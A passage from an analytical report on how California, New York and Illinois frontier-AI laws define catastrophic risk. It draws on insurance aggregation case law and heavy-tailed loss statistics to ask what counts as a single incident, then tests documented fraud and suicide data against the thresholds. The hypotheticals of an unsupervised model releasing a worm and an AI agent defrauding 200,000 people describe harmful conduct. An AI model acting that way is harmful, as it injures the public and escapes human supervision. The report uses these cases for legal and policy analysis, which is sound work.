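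This letter is evidence of pressure for a narrower definition, but not for the single-incident wording, which it does not mention. Some of its criticisms also concern language no longer in the bill. It objects to a $100 million threshold for the cost of computing power, which was in the March draft but not the July one, and it quotes the words "materially likely", which do not appear in the July definition. Its claim that the definition lacked clear thresholds is hard to accept, since the text gave figures for both casualties and damage, though the phrase "course of conduct" was vaguer.

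The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups commented on the September 5 version. They still opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further, objecting mainly to its focus on large companies, its treatment of trade secrets, its whistleblower rules and its penalties. On the definition, they complained that "specific and substantial danger", the condition for protecting a whistleblower, was subjective. They did not discuss incidents or schemes.

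Anthropic, which supported the bill, described catastrophic risks in its letter as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Read literally, "incident" applies only to the casualties. Anthropic was summarizing a long definition and may not have intended the distinction, but the wording suggests that the single-incident test was not a prominent part of the debate. The record contains evidence of a general push to narrow SB 53, but it does not show where this particular restriction came from.

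### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's July draft. The act defined *critical harm* as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

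Both nerve agent cases could have met this definition, subject to a causation test. Where another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. New York's definition could have covered many separate deaths, but only those that met this test.

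The Assembly committee's staff compared the two states' bills in both July and September and wrote that they defined the relevant risks similarly. That was true of the weapons and the property threshold, but the staff did not mention that New York's bill allowed separate harms to be added together, while California's allowed this only if the harms were linked.

When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she presented it as building on California's framework to give leading technology states a common standard. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The act now covers single incidents with 51 to 99 victims and models that evade control without committing a crime. It no longer allows separate incidents to be counted together, and it excludes most crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. If a model running a chemical plant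 recklessly caused an explosion that killed 120 workers, the original act might have applied, but the current one probably would not.

Illinois adopted the California definition in July 2026, including the single-incident test.

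## What counts as one incident

Because the state acts leave "incident" undefined, courts would have to decide how to count harm when no single victim's loss comes near the threshold but the total passes it, as in three invented cases:

- A model running without supervision writes a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) and releases it. Over nine days the worm hits 5,000 firms, which lose an average of $300,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total.
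- A gang gives an AI agent a list of phone numbers and leaves it to run scams. Over eight months the agent cheats 200,000 people out of an average of $6,000 each, or $1.2 billion.
- A developer updates a model that many people consult about their medicines. The new version misstates some doses, and over six months 80 users in different places suffer serious injuries.

Bad medical advice is not on the conduct list, so the flawed update would probably fall outside the definition no matter how a court counted the injuries. The case is still useful because manufacturers and their insurers have argued for decades over harms that follow this pattern.

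### Whether the test applies to deaths

The definition lists deaths and injuries, then property damage, then the phrase "arising from a single incident". Judges have two competing rules of thumb, or canons, for reading such a sentence. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase applies only to the item just before it, which here is property damage. Under the series-qualifier canon, a phrase at the end of a list applies to the whole list.

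In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), California's Supreme Court applied the last-antecedent rule to a dispute over a deputy sheriff's pay. White lost his rank and a 5% supplement when his department moved him from detective work to patrol, citing poor performance. State law let officers appeal a list of measures that began with dismissal and demotion and ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" limited the whole list, so White had no appeal. Chief Justice Bird held that the phrase limited only "transfer", partly because no comma separated the two. California's definition of catastrophic risk also has no comma before "arising".

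Federal judges have sometimes applied a qualifying phrase at the end of a list only to the last item, and sometimes to every item. LawProse's *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon* describes *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), in which the majority applied "involving a minor or ward" only to the last of three sexual offences. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the law covered equipment able to store or produce phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and the U.S. Supreme Court applied the quoted phrase to both verbs. It relied on the series-qualifier canon, on how closely the sentence joined the verbs, and on the comma before the phrase. Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority had treated the canon too much like a rule, and Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, argues that Alito was right.

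California's court has also found a limit to the last-antecedent rule. In *Yahoo Inc. v. Nat. Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA*, a case about an insurance policy, Justice Jenkins (2022) concluded that the rule gives no answer when a phrase could qualify either the last word of a group or the whole group, because both come immediately before it. He added, however, that the rule works best on a list followed directly by a qualifier. The definition of catastrophic risk looks more like such a list than Yahoo's policy did, so a court could not dismiss the narrow reading on grammar alone.

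The single-incident test almost certainly applies to deaths, and the exceptions in *White* are the better argument for this. Under them, the last-antecedent rule does not apply when a phrase fits every item in the list equally well, or when the sense of the whole act requires a wider reading. The single-incident phrase fits deaths at least as well as it fits property losses. The conduct list, which is attached to the same phrase, is an even stronger reason. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and the legislature can't have listed nerve agents, murder and assault only for cases where they caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

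### The deleted words

"Incident" has more than one reasonable interpretation, and grammar does not settle which is right. *Ambiguity Times Three* (Raphael 2025), a column by a California appellate judge, explains that courts look beyond a statute's text in such cases, so a court could turn to the bill's history. Bird did something similar in a footnote to *White*, finding some support in a late amendment that had lengthened the list of measures an officer could appeal.

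The amendments to SB 53 instead narrowed the text by removing "scheme, or course of conduct" after the July 2025 draft. This suggests that legislators considered adding linked events together and decided against it. Courts also try to give every word some effect, so "scheme" in the July draft presumably covered something that "incident" did not. On that view, the gang's common plan does not make 200,000 thefts one incident.

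The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since lawyers often list near-synonyms as a precaution and courts are supposed to read the act broadly. Above all, the deletion doesn't show how long one incident can last or how far it can spread. The worm's infections are connected even without the word "scheme", since each one causes the next.

Another part of the act, in AGORA's text, requires the form for reporting a critical safety incident to include "the date" of the incident. This weakly suggests that an incident happens at an identifiable time, although the date a long incident began might satisfy the requirement.

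### How insurance law counts losses

Insurers have had to count incidents for much longer than AI regulators. A liability policy typically pays up to a limit for each "occurrence", or each "accident" in older policies, after the customer has paid a deductible. An *aggregation rule* determines when several events or losses count as one. Kendall points out in *World Trade Center* that combining losses can favour either the insurer or the customer. A customer with one enormous loss may want to call it two occurrences and collect the limit twice, while a customer facing thousands of small claims may want to call them one and pay a single deductible.

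Most American states use the cause test, according to IRMI's *Variations on a Theme*, which cites *Donegal Mutual v. Baumhammers* (Pennsylvania, 2007). Courts using this test count the causes of the damage, however many people suffered it. In *State Farm v. Elizabeth N.* (California, 1992), a perpetrator molested two children at a day care centre over a month or more. The court treated the owner's failure to supervise the children as the cause and found one occurrence. The case gives only limited support for applying the test to a word like "incident" on its own, because the policy expressly combined injuries from repeated exposure to the same conditions and both sides had agreed to count by cause.

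Under the effects test, each injury or claim is its own occurrence. IRMI finds that the decisions discussing this test reject it. New York's highest court did so in *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insance Co.* (1959), after two walls in adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart during heavy rain. According to Simpson Thacher, a law firm, the court considered three approaches: one accident per injured person, one accident per main cause, and the "unfortunate event" test. The court chose the last and found two accidents, even though the same rain had fallen on both walls.

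Under the unfortunate event test, as Judge Rivera explains in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v National Union Fire Ins. Co* (2013), judges ask whether the incidents were close in time and place, and whether they formed one chain of causes that no new agent or factor interrupted. A car that struck one vehicle, ricocheted and hit a second more than 100 feet away was in one accident, because the impacts came an instant apart. But even a small gap can change the number of accidents. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a case in which a box on the back of a truck hit an overpass and fell onto the road, where two vehicles ran into it within minutes of each other. A federal appeals court counted three accidents.

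*Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. National Union Fire Insurance* concerned a priest who, according to the lawsuit, abused one child over about six years. Judge Rivera found several occurrences because the acts took place in different years and locations, so the diocese had to pay the first $250,000 under each yearly policy it drew on. Judges Graffeo and Smith, in separate opinions, saw only one occurrence. The test leaves room for judges to disagree about the same facts.

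### One attack or two

The largest dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Silverstein Properties held a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center and had arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence from roughly two dozen companies. Two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two.

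Only one insurer had issued a final policy by that morning, so the courts had to work out which draft each of the others had accepted. A form from Silverstein's broker, Willis, combined all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", whatever the time or area involved. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that three insurers had accepted the Willis form and that the attack was plainly one occurrence under it. Travelers had insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence", and the court found the word ambiguous. The *Johnson* line of cases did not resolve the ambiguity, because those cases mostly concerned liability to other people rather than damage to the customer's own property. The court therefore needed evidence of what Travelers and Silverstein had meant by the word.

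Two juries then reached different answers for different insurers. As Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006) recounts, the first found that nearly half the insurers owed only one limit, and the second found that nine others could owe two. Bagli (2004), in The New York Times, put the doubled coverage from those nine at up to $2.2 billion, so their second payment was worth up to $1.1 billion. Added to one full limit from everyone, that makes

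$3.5 billion + $1.1 billion = $4.6 billion,

which matches the total that Claims Journal (2006) reported when the appeals court upheld both verdicts.

English judges later faced the same question in a dispute between reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The contracts combined losses from one "event". English law distinguishes an event, which happens "at a particular time, at a particular place", from a cause, which can be a continuing state of affairs. Kendall says London arbitrators found two events, and a judge upheld their decision in 2013. The hijackers' shared plan did not count as an event, and the two hijackings were independent in time and location.

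"Incident" is much closer to "event" than to "cause", so the English case is the better guide for the frontier acts. The American litigation shows the risk of leaving such words undefined. Travelers and Silverstein could give evidence about what they had meant when they negotiated, but a court interpreting SB 53 would have to look for the intention of a whole legislature, and the best evidence is an unexplained deletion.

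### Batch clauses and hours clauses

Companies that dislike a court's way of counting can write their own aggregation rule. Such a rule would have helped General Electric in 2007, when it argued that all claims from exposure to a particular asbestos product were one occurrence. Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure* reports that the court counted each person's claim separately because the claimants' histories of exposure differed so much.

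A *batch clause* treats all claims from the same product defect as one loss, often dated to the first claim. If a factory contaminates 10,000 bottles of medicine, the manufacturer pays one deductible instead of thousands, and the insurer pays at most the limit for one loss. Nuclear liability law has similar wording for events with the same origin.

Catastrophe reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover disasters that affect many of their customers at once, often uses an *hours clause* to define a single event. Losses from one storm count as one event only if they fall within a set period, commonly 72 hours for wind and 168 hours for floods. The insurer can often choose when the period starts, so it picks the hours with the heaviest losses. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it saves the parties from arguing about whether the fourth day of a storm is still part of the same event.

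A court could not simply add either clause to the state acts. A legislature could, however, write its own aggregation rule.

### Counting the three AI cases

The table shows how many incidents each approach would produce. The last row groups losses by time alone.

| Approach | Worm | Scam gang | Flawed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | 1 | Probably 1 | 1 |
| Effects test | 5,000 | 200,000 | 80 |
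| Unfortunate event test | Probably 1 | 200,000 | Probably 80 |
| Batch clause | 1, if the worm exploited one defect in one product | No grouping, unless the claims come from a product defect | 1 |
| 72-hour clause | 3 | About 80 | About 60 |

A court can rule out the effects test for deaths and injuries. If every injured person were a separate incident, a nerve agent that killed 60 people in one station would cause 60 incidents with one death each, and no incident could ever meet the casualty threshold of more than 50 people.

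The cause test can also group too many harms into one incident, depending on how far back a court looks. The frontier acts regulate developers, so a lawyer could argue that the relevant cause is the developer's decision to release the model. Every harm anyone did with that model would then share a cause. Even ten million unconnected frauds of $200 each would count as a single incident, and the single-incident test would exclude almost nothing. A court could stop at a nearer cause, such as the gang's plan, but that is hard to reconcile with the deletion of "scheme".

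Something like New York's test or the English idea of an event therefore fits the statutory wording best, although a California court would not have to follow either. Both would probably count the scams as separate incidents, because the agent deceives each victim separately, over eight months and in different places. In the diocese's case, a shared perpetrator was not enough to join separate acts. The flawed update resembles the asbestos claims against General Electric, since its victims have one product in common but took different medicines, at different times, for different reasons.

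The worm is the hardest of the three cases. A lawyer arguing for 5,000 incidents would compare each firm's defences to the walls in *Johnson*, which failed separately under the same rain. The opposing lawyer would cite the ricocheting car, because each infected computer attacks the next without a new human decision. Biological weapons provide a better argument for counting one incident. The legislature named biological attacks among the dangers it feared, and a virus released once can kill people in many cities for months. If harm spread across time and distance were counted as separate incidents, the definition would miss most of an epidemic. The words "arising from" also allow the harm to be drawn out, as long as it comes from a single incident. A worm spreads much as a virus does, so a developer would be wise to treat the worm's $1.5 billion in damage as the total for one incident.

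A fixed time limit could give a different answer. Suppose the worm causes $900 million of damage in its first three days, $400 million in the next three and $200 million in the last three. Under a 72-hour limit, the largest incident would be $900 million, just below the threshold. Under a 168-hour limit, the first six days alone would come to $1.3 billion, which is above it.

As of December 2026, two of the three acts have yet to take effect, and no court ruling or official guidance on the meaning of "incident" is widely known. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's act every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of terms for frontier models and their developers. The Office of Emergency Services may have to form a view sooner, because it must ask developers on its reporting form why an incident qualifies. Their answers will not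 be public.

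## The arithmetic of single-event and cumulative thresholds

Suppose that a model contributes to n harmful events in a given period, with harms x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in dollars or deaths, and that the threshold is T. The harms pass the single-incident test if

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) > T.

They pass a cumulative test if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > T.

The harm from the largest single event cannot exceed the total harm, so anything that exceeds a single-incident threshold T also exceeds a cumulative threshold of T. The two tests give different results only when the total exceeds T but no single event does. For example, ten million frauds of $200 each total $2 billion, which exceeds a $1 billion threshold only if the harms are added together.

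### The rules each test needs

Merging or splitting events can change the harm attributed to the largest event but not the total. A single-incident test therefore needs a rule for where one event ends, which courts and insurers have struggled to supply. A cumulative test can do without that rule but needs a time window, a requirement that the harms share a cause, and a rule for counting them. Without these limits, the harms of almost any popular product would eventually add up to $1 billion.

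The choice of time window is partly a matter of convenience. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, it suggests that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. The start date also matters. If frauds cost $600 million from July to December and another $600 million from January to June of the next year, they pass a $1 billion threshold in a rolling 12-month window but may not in either calendar year.

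The common cause determines which events belong in the sum. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but a widely used model contributes marginally to an enormous number of harms. One option in the same paper is to count only direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The counting rule determines how much of each loss to include. Fraud predates chatbots, so the paper would usually count only the increase over a baseline. If fraudsters would have stolen $1.4 billion without the model, $2 billion in losses counts as $600 million, which is below the threshold. But it is unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one that still has competitors' models. If it includes competitors' models, each company could say that its own model adds little because another would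 have caused the same harm.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Suppose the harms are independent and come from the same probability distribution. If the average harm is finite, the largest event's share of the total,

max(x₁, …, xₙ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ),

tends to zero as n grows. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) presents this as a consequence of the law of large numbers. The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of events, while the largest harm grows more slowly.

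Some distributions have such heavy tails (so many very large values) that the average is infinite. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for large losses, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail index, controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above $2 billion are a quarter as common as losses above $1 billion when α is 2, and almost two-thirds as common when α is 0.65.

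The average loss is infinite if α is 1 or less. If α is below 1, the largest of n losses and their total both grow in proportion to n^(1/α), so the largest loss remains a sizeable share of the total however many events there are. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail* (2018) shows that this share falls as α rises. For many events, the ratio of the total to the largest loss averages 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.65, that is about 2.9, and the largest event accounts on average for more than a third of the harm.

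### Heavy tails in real losses

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of α from many fields. The last column below gives the formula's result for some of them.

| Type of loss | Estimated α | Average ratio of total to largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 2.5–3.3 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 2.5–3.3 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | About 0.85 | About 6.7 |
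| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 | 3.3 or more |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | 2.5 or more |

Other cyber data look at least as extreme. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the average loss from 719 malicious data breaches is about 47 times the median. For some other categories of cyber loss, the estimated α is below 0.5.

With losses like these, the two tests usually give the same result. If cyberattacks using a model cost $10 billion in a year, at least one of them probably cost more than $1 billion. Consumer fraud is different because a victim can lose only what they own or can borrow. The average loss is finite, and the largest loss is a tiny part of the total.

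American weather disasters are closer to cyberattacks. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists 453 events since 1980 that each cost at least $1 billion after inflation and together cost more than $3.2 trillion. NOAA, the federal agency that used to run the list, planned to add hundreds of events costing between $100 million and $1 billion. Those events would add at most $1 trillion to the total, so events above the billion-dollar threshold account for more than three-quarters of the cost of disasters above $100 million.

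No real loss is infinite, of course. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, though *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from one. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) describes pandemic deaths as only "apparently" infinite-mean, because they cannot exceed the world's population. Any such maximum makes the average finite, but it may take many events to notice. If losses start at $10,000, α is 0.65 and the maximum is $100 billion, the maximum begins to matter after roughly

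($100,000,000,000 / $10,000)^0.65 ≈ 35,000 events.

Heavy tails are also hard to identify from limited data. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that the largest war's share of casualties does not approach zero as the data grow, which suggests an infinite average. But *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) finds that epidemic deaths look just like data simulated from a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average. The largest epidemic's share falls as the data grow, but very slowly. For hacks that expose personal data, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) cannot distinguish a lognormal tail from a Pareto tail with a maximum. The distinction matters less to regulators than to statisticians, because either way a few events can dominate the total over any period that records are likely to cover.

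The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for AI. A faulty update can affect all of a model's users at once, so the yearly total might be close to zero for several years and then enormous. But the harm to each user could be small, and the total would not meet the single-incident threshold unless a court treated the update as the incident.

### Expected harm and F-N curves

The state laws apply to risks, so a developer also has to consider how likely each event is. A common summary is expected harm, the long-run average per year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each type of attack as

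expected yearly harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, including $49.65 billion from phishing, email fraud and common malware. They compare the total with SB 53's $1 billion but acknowledge that the act's figure is for a single incident, which most of these attacks would never approach. The estimate assumes no improvement in defences, and the large share from minor attacks comes from their own assumptions. It illustrates how far apart the two tests could be but is poor evidence of how far apart they are.

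Frequent small accidents and rare large ones can have the same expected harm. An F-N curve shows the difference by plotting F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes F(N) as the sum of the frequencies of all accidents with at least N deaths. A hypothetical chemical plant has an accident with one death every 10 years, one with 10 deaths every 100 years, and one with 100 deaths every 1,000 years. Then F(1) is 0.111, F(10) is 0.011 and F(100) is 0.001. Each type of accident contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.3.

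Regulators can draw a line on the same graph and treat anything above it as intolerable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes one point for such a line. Under this proposal, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The casualty figure is almost the same as California's, but HSE also gives a probability.

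The line's slope determines how strict the rule is for larger accidents. On logarithmic scales, a line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point would allow an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years. A slope of −2 would allow it only once in 500,000 years. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the Dutch nuclear regulator uses the steeper slope, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Its limit is one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and one in 10 million a year for 100 deaths.

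### One accident with 100 deaths or 100 accidents with one

A slope steeper than −1 expresses *catastrophe aversion*. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines this as a preference for spreading deaths more evenly across possible outcomes when the expected number stays the same. Standard cost-benefit analysis does not include this preference. The paper gives the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's value as $8 million per life, so 100 deaths cost $800 million whether they happen together or separately.

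One argument for giving the single accident more weight is that regulators should respond to public concern. In 1975, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for hazardous industrial sites, quotes a policy that decisions about whether a safety measure is worth its cost should take into account "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The economist Richard Zeckhauser describes the same attitude, writing that catastrophes "come as a big bundle", while thousands of people die every day without anyone calling it a social catastrophe.

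A stronger argument is that very large losses can do damage beyond the deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A country that lost most of its people might not recover. The argument is convincing for a pandemic that threatens a whole society, but much less so for an accident with 51 victims.

The main objection is that giving large accidents extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator counts an accident with N deaths as N^1.2 deaths. One accident with 100 deaths then counts as 251 deaths, so the regulator would rather prevent it than 250 separate deaths. Dying together can even be better for those involved. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide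 themselves up, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left grieving for the others.

The public may not want the extra weight either. Rheinberger and Treich describe a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, in which only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while about 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Most of the studies they review have similar results, but *Equity and Public Risk* found catastrophe aversion in a majority of participants, with 100 of 118 preferring the certain death of one person to a separate 1% risk of death for each of 100 people. A later replication found the opposite, with 42 of 53 choosing the 1% risks. Answers also change when researchers describe the same outcomes as lives saved instead of lives lost, so these surveys are a weak basis for any particular weight.

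F-N lines also have a technical flaw. A site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however low its expected deaths are. With a line of slope −1 through HSE's point, a site fails if its only possible accident kills exactly 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years, which amounts to 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000 passes, even though its expected deaths are six times as high, at about 0.075 a year.

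Unlike all these weightings, the single-incident test gives no weight to accidents below the threshold. Catastrophe aversion does not justify this. Rheinberger and Treich's definition depends on how many people die in each possible outcome, not on whether the deaths share a place, time or cause. By their definition, a faulty update with a small chance of killing 5,000 people in their own homes is as catastrophic as a factory explosion with the same chance of killing 5,000.

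### Two worked examples

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a single $1.1 billion loss. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1,100,000,000 = $11,000,000 a year.

This risk meets the severity threshold and the single-incident test, while a certain $2 billion loss from small frauds does not, even though the expected loss from the frauds is about 182 times as large. To rank the two equally, a regulator would have to count each dollar lost in the single event as much as $182 lost to fraud.

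That comparison may understate the rare event's losses, since a disaster that passes $1.1 billion might go far beyond it. If $1.1 billion is instead the minimum, and larger losses follow a Pareto tail with α = 0.65, capped at $1 trillion, the average loss per event rises to about $32 billion and the expected loss to about $320 million a year. That is still only about a sixth of the losses from fraud. Deaths, or damage that a society could not repair, would change the comparison more than any plausible property loss.

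The other example concerns deaths. If a model adds a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for each of its 100 million users, the expected number of deaths is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 a year.

If the risks are independent, more than 50 people will almost certainly die, but in separate incidents. The chance of 50 or fewer deaths is below one in a million. These risks would not exceed HSE's guideline for individual risk either, because HSE generally considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. HSE does recognize that low individual risks can add up to a total that society will not accept.

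Nobody could find these deaths in overall mortality figures. HSE puts the background risk of death at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so around a million of the users would die anyway. That number would typically vary by about 1,000 through chance alone, which is ten times the model's effect. The extra deaths would be easier to detect if they all had the same rare cause, such as an overdose of one drug that normally kills 400 of these users a year. A rise to 500 would be unlikely to be due to chance. But each of the 500 deaths would have only a one-in-five chance of being due to the model, so a family could not show from these figures alone that the model caused their relative's death.

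## Documented AI harms tested against the definition

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test four kinds of AI harm against California's definition of catastrophic risk. These were fraud, suicide and mental illness, sexualized images, and influence on opinion and elections. None of the four meets the definition. Removing the single-incident test would probably change the result only for fraud that an AI agent commits without human supervision.

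| Harm | Death, serious injury or property loss? | Over the threshold in one incident? | On the conduct list? | Covered without the single-incident test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by people using AI | Yes | No | Probably not, because people supervise it | Probably not |
| Fraud by an unsupervised AI agent | Yes | No | Yes, as theft | Yes, if the total could exceed $1 billion |
| Suicide and mental illness | Deaths count, mental illness may not | No | No | No |
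| Sexualized images | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Persuasion and wrong voting information | No | No | No | No |

Most of these harms would still fall outside the definition because of its conduct list, including the human-oversight condition. The definition also excludes sexualized images and changed opinions, however numerous, because it counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Many of these exclusions are probably deliberate. Goodwin, a law firm, describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

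### Fraud

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labels 22,364 of them as related to AI, with losses of $893 million.

A complaint gets this label if it mentions AI, so the count can both miss AI scams and include other scams. Victims who never suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention AI, and the FBI thinks this is true of many investment scam victims. A person who lost money in a fake "AI trading" fund might mention AI even if the fraudsters used none.

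The average loss in the labelled complaints is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. That doesn't mean AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and they are expensive with or without AI:

| Investment complaints in 2025 | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI-related | 4,356 | $632 million | About $145,000 |
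| All | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | About $118,500 |

The gap shrinks to about 22% within investment fraud. AI may make these scams more profitable, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI.

No single loss comes close to the threshold. It would take almost 7,000 average AI-related investment losses to exceed $1 billion. Even the 2025 total is $107 million short, although losses could easily pass the threshold if they were added together or counted differently. Deleting the single-incident test would leave the definition with no time window, and at the 2025 rate the recorded losses would pass $1 billion after about 13 and a half months. Undercounting might matter even more. Complaints labelled as AI-related account for 4.3% of all reported losses, and a share of 4.8% would have put the 2025 total over the threshold.

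But the definition concerns what one developer's frontier model contributes, while the FBI figure covers every kind of AI tool. Some of the losses involve cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, which may come from specialized models far below the computing threshold. The FBI's figures don't separate the losses by model or developer, or measure how much the fraudsters would have stolen without AI.

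Taking money by deception can be theft under the conduct list, but people still run much of this fraud. Cryptocurrency investment scams were the largest source of reported losses in 2025, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. If those workers decide which of a chatbot's messages to send, they are supervising it.

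The broader wording in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which counted losses from one "scheme, or course of conduct", might not have covered many more cases either. Fake investment clubs, which use AI-generated videos and voices to attract members, led to about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses, but that total is for the whole category of fraud, and one gang's share would be smaller.

### Suicide and mental illness

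OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted these shares into 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The three groups overlap, so these figures can't be added together.

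To make the estimates, the company worked with clinicians on detailed descriptions of worrying conversations and then looked for them in real use. OpenAI warns that any system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some people who are not in danger. Suppose that 600,000 users a week really show signs of suicidal planning, and that the system catches 90% of them but also flags 0.08% of everyone else. It would flag

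540,000 + 0.0008 × 799,400,000 ≈ 1,180,000 people,

which is close to the published estimate, but more than half would be false alarms. These error rates are invented. They show how much a small error can matter when almost everyone is in the group without symptoms.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and some may get useful help from it. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare, for instance, similar people with and without access to it, or users' health before and after a major update.

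OpenAI also published evidence about the model's answers, which bears more directly on whether the model contributed to harm. It estimated that a GPT-5 update reduced the rate of inadequate answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On more than 1,000 test conversations, the share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who assessed the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these figures measures what users did after the chat.

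If deaths could be added together across incidents, the casualty threshold would be very low for a product this popular. The total would exceed 50 if the model contributed materially to the deaths of about one in every 23,500 of those 1.2 million people. No reliable estimate of the actual proportion exists. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and suicides in different homes on different days would almost certainly count as separate incidents.

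Even without that test, the conduct list would exclude them, because a chatbot that encourages someone to attempt suicide isn't helping with a listed weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A lawyer could argue that the same words from a human would amount to murder or assault, but would have to show that the hypothetical human had the necessary intent. A lawyer could also argue that a model evades its developer's control when it gives an answer the developer trained it to avoid. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make almost any chatbot mistake count as evasion.

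It is also unclear whether "serious injury" includes mental illness, such as psychosis or mania. Emotional attachment to a chatbot would be harder still to call an injury, even if it made someone neglect their family or job.

### Sexualized images

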